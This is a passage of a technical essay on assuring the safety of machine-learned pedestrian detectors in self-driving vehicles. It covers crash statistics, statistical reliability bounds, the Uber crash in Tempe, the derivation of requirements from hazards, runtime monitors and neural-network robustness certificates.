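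The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison from federal crash reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

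So evidence about the finished product is now strong for injuries, at least for one company in a few cities, but much weaker for deaths. Demonstrating Bloomfield and Rushby's milder target of one death per billion miles would take about eleven times as many miles as Waymo had driven by June, all without a death. The evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Waymo does not use these statistics to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It relies on its safety case, which has to justify the decision before the new version has driven enough miles to produce such statistics.

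### Assumptions behind the 3/n bound

The formula assumes that the tests resemble what the component will meet in service. Bloomfield and Rushby want testers to draw cases at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs. Testers must also judge every result correctly, which for a detector means having accurate labels. Even a long record can miss part of the profile. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, for example, so its record is weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a blizzard. A gap like this matters more for a learned component, because engineers have less reason to trust it beyond the cases they tested.

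Kläs and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 5 in 10,000 of the images in service will fall outside the conditions that the test covers, perhaps because the car has crossed a border or the design of the signs has changed, and that the detector will fail on every one. Those failures would use up a quarter of the permitted failure rate, so the detector can miss only about 105 of the 100,000 test images instead of 148. The figure of 5 in 10,000 depends partly on expert judgement, so even a calculation about the finished product involves some judgement.

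The formula also assumes independent trials. The shuttle's team needs 30,000 pedestrians without a long gap in detection, which would take 60 days at 500 pedestrians a day. If the team counted frames instead, and each person stayed in view for 50 frames, it would reach 30,000 in little more than a day, but it would have tested only about 600 people. Consecutive frames of the same person are nearly identical, so a detector that finds someone in one frame will probably find them in the next. Counting people removes most of this dependence, although nurses who cross every morning in the same uniform are not fully independent trials either.

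The bound applies only to the model that the team tested, so retraining is the biggest problem. A network with fixed weights does not wear out, but developers retrain networks when they find difficult cases, and retraining can change the output for any input. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours then goes back to zero. Updates to conventional software raise the same problem, but a programmer can often show that an edit does not affect a critical function.

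Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It says this is common in vehicle safety research and that splitting the miles would make the comparison less precise. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but it cannot establish the failure rate of a new release, which Waymo has to assess by other means.

### What confidence in the process can add

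Aircraft engineers face even lower targets, and they meet them by examining the design as well as testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this examination leaves the engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and the system then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about another 10n hours without failing. Testing alone would give only even odds of another n hours without failure.

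This method, conservative Bayesian inference, can make testing practical. When a new system enters service, few copies are in use, so the engineers may need confidence in only the first 100,000 hours. Testing for 10,000 hours is then enough. A first year of safe operation supports confidence in the second, when more copies are in use, and so on. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman objects to extending trust in this way on the basis of tests and experience alone, but accepts it when the engineers had good reason for confidence at the start. The earliest users still bear more risk than later ones.

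A system without faults never fails, so engineers who are 95% confident that theirs has none already expect, before any testing, at least a 95% chance that it will never fail. The test only helps with the remaining 5%, so the conclusion depends mostly on the 95% and is a guess if that figure is a guess.

For a pedestrian detector, the 95% would be worse than a guess, because nobody can believe the detector has no faults when its own test report includes people it missed. Kläs and colleagues consider remaining faults likely in any learned component, and engineers cannot rule them out by examining the network. A team could make the weaker claim that careful work makes a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely. To support it, the team would need to know how well other detectors built with the same care had performed.

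### Whether process ratings predict quality

For conventional software, researchers have used the five levels of the Capability Maturity Model to study whether better processes go with better products. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from one large IT firm. Higher maturity levels went with higher quality. Reaching those levels took extra effort, but the improvement in quality saved more effort than that, so projects needed less time and effort overall.

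In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter used twenty years of data on a single inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. Over that period, the firm that wrote it rose from level 1 to level 5. They analysed 7,545 defects and estimated the probability that each was severe, controlling for the project's size and complexity and the clarity of its requirements. Defects from work at higher levels were significantly less likely to be severe, and the benefit was greater for large or complex projects.

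Following one system at one firm removes many of the differences that make companies hard to compare. But the firm's tools and its programmers' experience presumably improved over the same years as its level rose, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the process. The result also concerns the share of known defects that were severe, while a customer would care more about how often the software failed.

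Harter and colleagues also cite figures from Hewlett-Packard, which they call anecdotal. The company aimed to cut both post-release defects and serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, defects per unit of code had fallen sixfold, but serious and critical defects had fallen only 2.5-fold. A manager who looked only at the total would have overestimated the improvement in safety.

Together, these results moderately support the claim that better processes produce better conventional software. They give weaker support for trusting a particular product because of its developer's rating, and that support is weaker still if the firm has improved its paperwork more than its actual practices, as may happen.

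None of these studies covers learned components, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over. Harter and colleagues expected higher levels to prevent severe defects because engineers at those levels review requirements and designs carefully. A trained network has no readable design to review. Harter and colleagues also found that the benefit was smaller when requirements were ambiguous, unclear or incomplete, as they usually are for a pedestrian detector.

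Researchers could test the idea by having assessors grade a few dozen detectors, running them all on the same new images, and checking whether the detectors with higher grades missed fewer people. Without such results, a 3 for data pedigree gives a manager some reason to expect a good detector, but no basis for estimating its miss rate.

### Process evidence inside an argument

A safety case can also rest on process evidence, so choosing one over a maturity scale does not settle the dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby accept observations of a system's "means of construction" as evidence for a claim. In AMLAS, the team uses one branch of the argument to show that the model's development was sufficient, and supports it partly with a development log. But NASA's validation scores depend partly on evidence about the product.

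Kläs and colleagues give each kind of evidence its own branch of the argument. In the first, the team argues from tests and operation that the failure rate is below the target. In the second, it argues that it has avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. The second branch matters most when the target is lenient. A driver-assistance warning that often fails to sound may still be better than no warning, so a team could meet its target with a poor detector that it could easily have improved.

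In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) assess the product by calculating the probability that a classifier will misclassify a random input. They combine an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in service with evidence of how well the classifier copes with small changes to its inputs. A robustness certificate, which proves that a network's output stays within bounds for a defined set of inputs, is also evidence about the product. But in their template for the safety argument, the team mainly has to defend a claim about process, namely how rigorously it carried out the steps of the calculation.

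A reviewer of the shuttle's safety case can ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the detector were bad. Suppose the claim is that the detector finds pedestrians at night. The labelling procedure and design review minutes would look much the same either way, so they provide little direct support. A detector that missed one pedestrian in a hundred would be very unlikely to find all 3,000 in a night-time test. But that result would be much weaker evidence if an engineer had used some of the test clips to tune the detector. The reviewer could not tell this from the score, and would need the team's records of who used which clips and when.

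## Wrong requirements and the step from component to system

A detector can find all 3,000 pedestrians in a properly run test and still be dangerous if the team gave it the wrong requirements. Maturity scales are poorly suited to catching this error because all the work that assessors grade may still be good. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, that prompted the UL 4600 project involved wrong requirements, along with several other faults.

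### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done.

The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its recent positions with a typical goal for its class. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of the class "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

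| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
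| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path across the road from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. Preventing the collision would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed the software to use. In such cases, the software held back the brakes for one second, without first alerting the operator, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her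 at 39 mph. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Requirement, component and combination

The missing goal was a fault in a requirement. The path-prediction software did what Uber had designed it to do, and would have passed any test against that design. The rule against braking hard just to soften an impact was another faulty requirement.

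The unstable classification was a fault in a component. Tests with people pushing bicycles could have exposed it, and more images of them might have fixed it.

The loss of tracking history did harm only because an unstable classifier was combined with a path predictor that did not keep an object's past positions. Either problem matters less without the other. The one-second delay also depended on something outside the software, an operator who was watching the road.

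Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Correcting a single fault might not have been enough, because Uber also limited how fast the car's deceleration could increase to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation suggests that a car that began to brake at once, within this limit, would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second after the crash. By the same calculation, a car with the higher limit would have hit her at between 20 and 25 mph.

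Uber changed all of these features before it resumed testing. In its simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that this version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which fix mattered most.

The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no corporate safety plan, no proper mechanisms for assessing risk and no staff with a background in safety management. A maturity assessor would probably have given the division low marks, and a cautious manager might then have kept its cars off the road. But the engineers would not have learned from those marks to consider people who cross outside crosswalks.

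### From a hazard to a testable number

In the second stage of AMLAS, a team writes ML safety requirements and has to close what Hawkins and colleagues call a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the component and the explicit requirements they test it against. Their suggested performance requirements for a pedestrian detector are that it locates the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position in each frame and identifies the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Their robustness requirements are that it performs as required in the expected range of lighting and identifies people whatever their pose.

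The second performance requirement covers people the detector misses, which the shuttle's box rule did not. But accuracy usually counts correct results on empty frames too. If 93% of the test frames contain nobody, a detector that never reports anyone meets the requirement. The 5-pixel limit also has to be converted back into metres. Suppose the shuttle estimates distance from where a person's feet touch the ground, using a camera two metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Five pixels then correspond to an error of about one metre for someone 20 metres away, and about four metres for someone 40 metres away.

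The shuttle's team can get a more useful requirement by starting from the hazard. The derivation below uses invented numbers.

| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle hits someone at a crossing because the detector has not reported them | The team has listed the places where people cross |
| Distance at which the person comes into view | 14 m | Parked cars never hide anyone for longer |
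| Braking distance from 15 km/h | 5.8 m | The shuttle brakes at 1.5 m/s², so that standing passengers keep their balance |
| Distance covered before braking starts | 2.5 m | The planning software and brakes respond within 0.6 seconds |
| Gap to leave in front of the person | 2 m | The person does not walk towards the shuttle |
| Distance left for detection | 3.7 m, or eight full frames | The camera takes ten frames a second |
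| Longest tolerable gap in detection | Five frames | The planning software needs three detections in a row |
| Tolerable collisions | One in 50 years | The operator and the regulator accept this |
| Pedestrians at crossings | 182,500 a year | There are 500 a day, as at present |
| Chance that a longer gap ends in a collision | 1 in 1,000 | One person in 100 is in the shuttle's path at the critical moment, and nine out of ten of those get out of the way |
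| Tolerable share of pedestrians with a longer gap | 1 in 9,125, rounded to 1 in 10,000 | Gaps are no more likely when someone is in the path |

The performance requirement is therefore that the detector loses no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians for more than five frames in a row. The shuttle's operator monitors this claim with a safety performance indicator. The robustness requirement applies the same limit at night and in rain, and to people on crutches or in wheelchairs.

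A reviewer can challenge each assumption and see what changes. Near a hospital, perhaps only half the people in the shuttle's path could get out of the way, and the limit would then be about 1 in 46,000. If standing passengers need gentler braking, at 1 m/s², the braking distance grows to 8.7 metres and leaves less than two frames for detection. Even a perfect detector would then be too late, so the shuttle would have to drive more slowly.

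However, the first row repeats Uber's mistake by covering only people at crossings, as does the example from Hawkins and colleagues on which the shuttle's original requirement was modelled. The calculation leaves out anyone who steps out between parked cars halfway along the street. Experts could confirm every later step without noticing the omission. The team could also simulate a shuttle that meets the requirement and find no problem, because the simulated pedestrians all use the crossings.

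In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The shuttle's argument may be valid, but it rests on a false premise about where people cross. AMLAS leaves that premise to the safety case for the whole vehicle, so somebody has to find the error there.

### Finding what nobody asked for

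Engineers have several structured methods for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they suppose that a component fails and work out the consequences. This would suit Uber's unstable classifier but could easily overlook the path predictor, which worked as designed. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each intended behaviour. Applying "other than" to "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" leads fairly directly to the Tempe crash. In system-theoretic process analysis, they ask when providing, omitting or mistiming a control action would be dangerous. For the shuttle, asking when braking itself is dangerous should lead them to consider the standing passengers.

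People must know enough to answer the questions these methods raise, and Uber's staff did. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators told NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and that their training had prepared them for it. Anyone who compared the training course with the software design could have written the defeater "people cross here, and the path predictor has no goal for them". Talking to a system's operators is therefore an easy way to find defeaters.

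Paterson and colleagues describe a similar benefit in medicine. The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. A team applying AMLAS to it had significant difficulty defining the scope and the safety requirements. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's output might contribute to them. Some hazards may still appear only in use. With one tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, the team discovered during deployment that the software could correctly classify a sample as cancer, and so pass a test of classification alone, but mark too little of the affected tissue.

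Outside reviewers can bring knowledge that the team lacks. Wagner and Carlan require a safety case for an autonomous vehicle to argue that the team has identified all relevant accidents, hazards and causes, which gives reviewers an explicit claim to challenge. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona have a group of experts evaluate each company's application before allowing it to test on the state's roads. Arizona had no such process at the time of the crash.

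There is little comparative evidence on how well AMLAS finds missing requirements. Paterson and colleagues point to independent applications such as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake. They are also running their own case studies, from which they expect qualitative insights. A stronger test would give several teams the same system with some requirements deliberately removed, have each team use a different method, and count how many of the missing requirements each team recovered.

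### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

A team can identify the right hazard and still choose a metric that doesn't measure it. Suppose three detectors each miss 2% of frames, and each pedestrian is in view for 50 frames. The table shows how often each detector breaks the shuttle's five-frame limit.

| How the misses fall | Pedestrians lost for more than five frames | Number on the shuttle's route |
|---|---|---|
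| Independently in each frame | 1 in 350 million | One in about 1,900 years |
| After a miss, a 50% chance of missing the next frame too | 1 in 70 | About 2,600 a year |
| In blocks of 20 frames | 1 in 20 | About 9,100 a year |

The first detector's chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.02⁶, or about 6 in 100 billion, and a gap of that length can start at only 45 frames. The second detector's gaps average two frames, but 1 in 32 lasts at least six. The third detector misses people in blocks of 20 frames, which is 40% of the time a person is in view, so a 2% average means that it misses one person in 20 for two seconds.

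Real detectors rarely behave like the first one, because successive frames of the same person are so alike. A detector of the second type that misses 2% of frames would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the chance of a miss being followed by another were below about 17%. The team can't calculate that chance from the average miss rate, so it has to measure the lengths of the gaps.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a way to use such measurements in a safety case. Its method is to list the hazardous patterns of single-frame errors, then use a formula to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence from the probabilities of those patterns. The formula can differ between conditions. For example, rain may make errors follow one another more often, so a formula that works on dry days could give too low a bound on wet ones.

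Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to test the effect of gaps in detection. They replaced the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a model that produced errors on demand. In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the error model intermittently hid that vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in a larger share of frames prevented more collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short enough.

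### Why a rating belongs to one system

The same experiments produced a different result for a pedestrian crossing the car's path. This time the detector found the person in every frame, but the tracking software sometimes failed to match the person between frames and treated them as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, the driving software could no longer estimate the person's speed and did not brake, much as in Tempe. Frequent, brief losses were dangerous with someone approaching from the side, although they had been easier to handle than rare ones when the car was following a vehicle.

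In another test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car failed even when the error model gave it the pedestrian's exact position. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute this to the driving software. Buying a more accurate detector would not have helped in that situation.

How many frames in a row a detector can safely miss also varies between vehicles. In the example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car loses track of a stopped vehicle ahead after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that never misses more than ten frames in a row would avoid that crash, but the shuttle, whose limit is five, could hit someone if it used the same detector.

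A rating earned in the first vehicle therefore does not carry over to the shuttle, though some of the evidence behind it might. If the supplier published how long the gaps lasted in each kind of weather and for each kind of pedestrian, the shuttle's team could compare those figures with its own limit. The team would still have to check that the camera, its mounting height and the streets were similar enough.

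### What redundancy and monitors change

A second sensor can make a modest detector acceptable. Suppose the shuttle's camera and its laser scanner each lose 1 in 100 pedestrians for too long, and either can trigger the brakes. If their failures are independent, both lose the same pedestrian only 1 time in 10,000, which meets the requirement.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians cross in heavy rain, and that each sensor loses one in five of them. Each can still lose 1 in 100 overall if it does better in dry weather, but both will lose the same person about 1 time in 1,200, roughly eight times as often as multiplying their individual rates would give. The team can discover this only by testing both sensors on the same people in the same weather, because separate component ratings don't measure how often the sensors fail together.

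Runtime monitors, which check a component's output while it operates, have a different weakness, because a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) accepts this limitation and concentrates on the errors that matter most for safety, such as wrong positions and speeds. The limitation is tolerable if the monitor covers the hazardous errors, but someone must first identify them correctly. A monitor that checks for pedestrians only at crossings would miss pedestrians elsewhere, as the detector would.

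Monitors also raise false alarms. At ten frames a second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames means that the shuttle brakes unnecessarily three or four times an hour, with passengers standing. The team could wait for several alarms in a row, but each extra frame uses up one of the eight that the shuttle has for detection. Uber faced the same trade-off, and told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It reported no increase in false alarms in the later tests without the delay, but those cars drove no faster than 25 mph.

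### Credible parts and the whole

Engineers who assemble simulations have the same problem as those who assemble vehicles, because they connect models from different teams and suppliers, each with its own credibility assessment. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, published in June 2026, argues that the combined simulation may not be credible even if every model in it is, because errors that are acceptable in each model can add up. The paper examines five approaches, including NASA's standard and Sandia's maturity model, and finds that none has a systematic method for combining assessments. It also criticizes the approaches for relying largely on what developers report about their own models, which is a particular weakness when a supplier does not share its test data.

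Errors in separate models can accumulate. Suppose the shuttle's team predicts braking distance with separate models of the brakes, the tyres and the road surface, and an error in any one of them can make the real distance 5% longer than predicted. If all three errors lengthen the distance, it is 1.05³, or about 1.16, times the prediction. That adds 0.9 metres to the 5.8 metres in the derivation and leaves the detector with six frames instead of eight. The errors might also cancel out, and the team cannot tell from the three assessments alone which will happen.

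Another problem is that engineers validate each model for a certain range of inputs, but once the models are connected, one may feed another values outside that range. The paper therefore recommends finding out how much each model affects the result that matters for the decision in the relevant scenarios, while keeping every model within its validated range.

The available tools for this are incomplete. Standard sensitivity analysis measures the influence of single parameters, not of a whole model. Some statistical methods need only one simulation run but detect only linear relationships. Machine-learning researchers sometimes remove parts of a neural network to see which ones matter, but if an engineer removes a model from a simulation, the next model has no input. The paper suggests replacing the model with a simplified or degraded version instead.

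*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* is a review with no experiments, so it does not show how often credible models combine badly or how well its suggestion would work. But Piazzoni and colleagues had already done something similar when they replaced a car's perception with an adjustable source of errors. The shuttle's team could test its planning software the same way, lengthening the gaps in detection until the simulated shuttle starts to hit people. If that happens at four frames, one of the assumptions behind the five-frame limit is wrong.

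## What robustness certificates add

A few raindrops on the shuttle's lens can make the box around a pedestrian vanish, and its team cannot test every pattern of drops. For some kinds of disturbance, engineers can replace testing with proof. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output stays the same, or within set bounds, for every input in a defined region. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, it establishes that

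f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. If ε is 2/255, each pixel value in an image may rise or fall by up to two of the 255 steps between black and white. A tiny colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 such values, each with five options, so the certificate covers about 10^5,670 images.

### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

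One way to obtain a certificate is to start with the range of each input and compute the range each neuron can take, layer by layer, up to the output.

Suppose a toy network takes a single pixel with value 0.5, and ε is 0.1, so the pixel x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer has two neurons, a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x), and each can range from 0 to 0.2. The network reports a pedestrian when the score 0.3 − a − b is positive. Using only these ranges, a verification tool has to allow for a and b both being 0.2, which gives a score of −0.1, so it cannot prove that the score is always positive. But a and b can't both be 0.2, because at least one of them is always 0. If the tool splits the range at x = 0.5, then a is 0 in the lower half and b is 0 in the upper half. The score is then at least 0.1 in both halves, which proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every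 x in the range.

The best current tools also track how neurons depend on each other, which gives tighter ranges, and they keep splitting unresolved cases. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that changes the output) or a timeout. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers now handle networks much larger than a few thousand neurons, although *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes from NP-completeness that formal verification is intractable beyond that size.

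### Randomised smoothing

The other main method works on any classifier, however large. Engineers make many copies of the input, add random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and take the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the winning label has probability p, greater than one half, under this noise. The vote then stays the same for every input within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

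where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. (Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, so a large change to one pixel counts as much as small changes to many.) The reason is that a small shift of the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the share of votes cannot change much.

Engineers have to estimate p from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, they can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.80, the largest possible for any classifier with that many copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports results for handwritten digits at this noise level. Basic smoothing gives the right label for 96.6% of images, and certifies it for 85.6% at radius 0.5, 69.0% at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. A radius of 0.75 allows each of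 a digit's 784 pixels to change by about 7 steps out of 255.

A layer-by-layer proof has no exceptions if the verification software is correct. A smoothing certificate with 99.9% confidence has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 could include ten false ones. However, smoothing only requires engineers to run the network, not to have access to its weights. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the method to a large pretrained image classifier with 88.6% accuracy. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, so even with only 100 copies of each frame, the shuttle's computer would have to run its network 1,000 times a second.

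### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 24, with 3,373 cases. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property, in the other 1,182.

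| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

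A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every case for the largest network in the table, partly because some of those cases allow only one pixel to change, but left over a third of the cases for the tiny transformers unresolved. The most worrying result for a car maker is that one traffic-sign classifier recognises 96% of the German signs in its test set, yet no tool proved a single case. Results were much better for a simplified object detector, which takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The winner proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence.

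The people who proposed several of the benchmarks had removed the easy cases, so these shares do not show how many ordinary images a team could certify. Other results in the competition report are a better guide, because they cover all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to make certification easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% at ε = 2/255. A network trained for ε = 8/255 had 35.5% certified and classified only 57.2% correctly, which is too low for a pedestrian detector, however robust it is.

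Verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one answer and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases without a penalty, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. But a false proof is hard to catch unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed cases with known counterexamples and warn that the remaining cases may not expose a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a team that relies on a certificate should at least repeat the run with a second tool.

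### Certificates in scores and arguments

On a maturity scale, a certificate counts towards verification. Sandia has no agreed replacement for solution verification in learned models, and a certificate could fill part of that gap because it covers a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. An assessor who had given the shuttle's detector a 1 for verification might raise the score to 2 after seeing certificates for several thousand images. Sandia's 2007 criteria do not mention ε, so the assessor would have to judge how large a region deserves the higher level. Sandia also limits validation scores by verification scores, so the new level could allow a higher validation score.

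But a perfectly robust network can still be useless. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog". A detector that never reports a pedestrian would likewise receive a certificate for every image at every ε.

In a safety case, the certificate supports one narrow claim, for example that small changes in pixel values do not make the detector lose the person in any of 5,000 images. AMLAS has a place for such proofs in its verification stage. To get from there to a claim about pedestrians in service, the team needs three more claims, and it cannot prove any of them by analysing the network. (It also needs the right requirement, since a detector can satisfy a bad rule robustly.)

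The first is that the certified changes match real disturbances. A raindrop changes a few hundred pixels by far more than ε = 2/255 and leaves the rest unchanged. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes geometric properties as ones that don't depend on what the data mean, and a limit on pixel changes is one such property. Some researchers certify more realistic changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 cases. But those movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, while the shuttle travels 42 centimetres between frames.

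The team also has to show that the label at x is right and stays right throughout the region. Dong and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that in common image datasets, images with different labels lie at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the usual ε. This may not hold for the shuttle at night. An image of a distant person in dark clothes might differ from an image of the empty road by only a few brightness steps. A certificate for the empty-road image could then cover the image with the person, and would prove that the detector misses them.

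Finally, the certified inputs have to cover the conditions in which the detector operates, because five thousand certificates for images taken on dry days do not show that it is robust on wet nights.

### Weighting robustness by use

Dong and colleagues address coverage with a model of reliability. They divide the space of possible inputs into m cells, each small enough that all its inputs should share one true label. For cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in service falls in the cell, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from it. The probability of an error on the next input is then

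λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

An invented example for the shuttle uses three broad conditions instead of millions of cells. Daytime accounts for 70% of inputs, dry nights for 25% and wet nights for 5%. Their error rates are 0.1%, 0.4% and 6%, respectively. Weighted by share of inputs, the overall error rate is 0.0007 + 0.0010 + 0.0030 = 0.0047, or about 1 in 200. Wet nights account for nearly two-thirds of the errors despite being only 5% of inputs, so the team should work on those first.

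Dong and colleagues first tried the model on artificial points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell from the density of the collected data, and each cell's error rate by running the network on random points within it. The cells' error rates averaged 0.30%, or 0.49% when weighted by how often inputs fall in each cell. The weighted average was higher because errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

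There are far too many cells to check for images, so Dong and colleagues used compressed versions of the images to estimate how common each kind is, then examined a sample of regions. The results for two CIFAR-10 networks show why robustness can matter when choosing a model.

| Training | Error on test images | Error rate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| On deliberately perturbed images | 16.3% | 9.7% |

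The first network makes fewer test errors, but the second scores better under the reliability model. However, the model treats every input within a region as equally likely, and in this experiment each pixel value could change by up to a tenth of its full range. If a real camera never produces such noise, the first network may still be the better choice. Robust training also cut the mean average precision of a ground robot's traffic-sign detector from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may make a detector less reliable overall.

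The model is weakest in cells that contain no labelled data. Dong and colleagues take the majority vote of the network's own outputs as the true label for such a cell. If the shuttle's detector missed every wheelchair user in a cell, the majority label would be that nobody was there, and the model would count no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a network has regions of failure, and suggest paying people to label those inputs.

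Dong and colleagues also estimate each λᵢ by sampling, but a proof could replace the sampling. If a certified region with the right label fills 80% of a cell, then λᵢ is at most 20%, assuming again that inputs are spread evenly. (They write that λᵢ should equal the certified share, but they must mean the uncertified share.) When they tried a formal verifier on one image for each of four networks, it could not certify any of the four images at the radius they needed.

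### What 99% coverage would prove

The same formula gives a simple bound. Suppose that certified cells with correct labels hold 99% of the operational probability. The error rate is 0 in those cells and at most 1 in the others, so

λ ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%.

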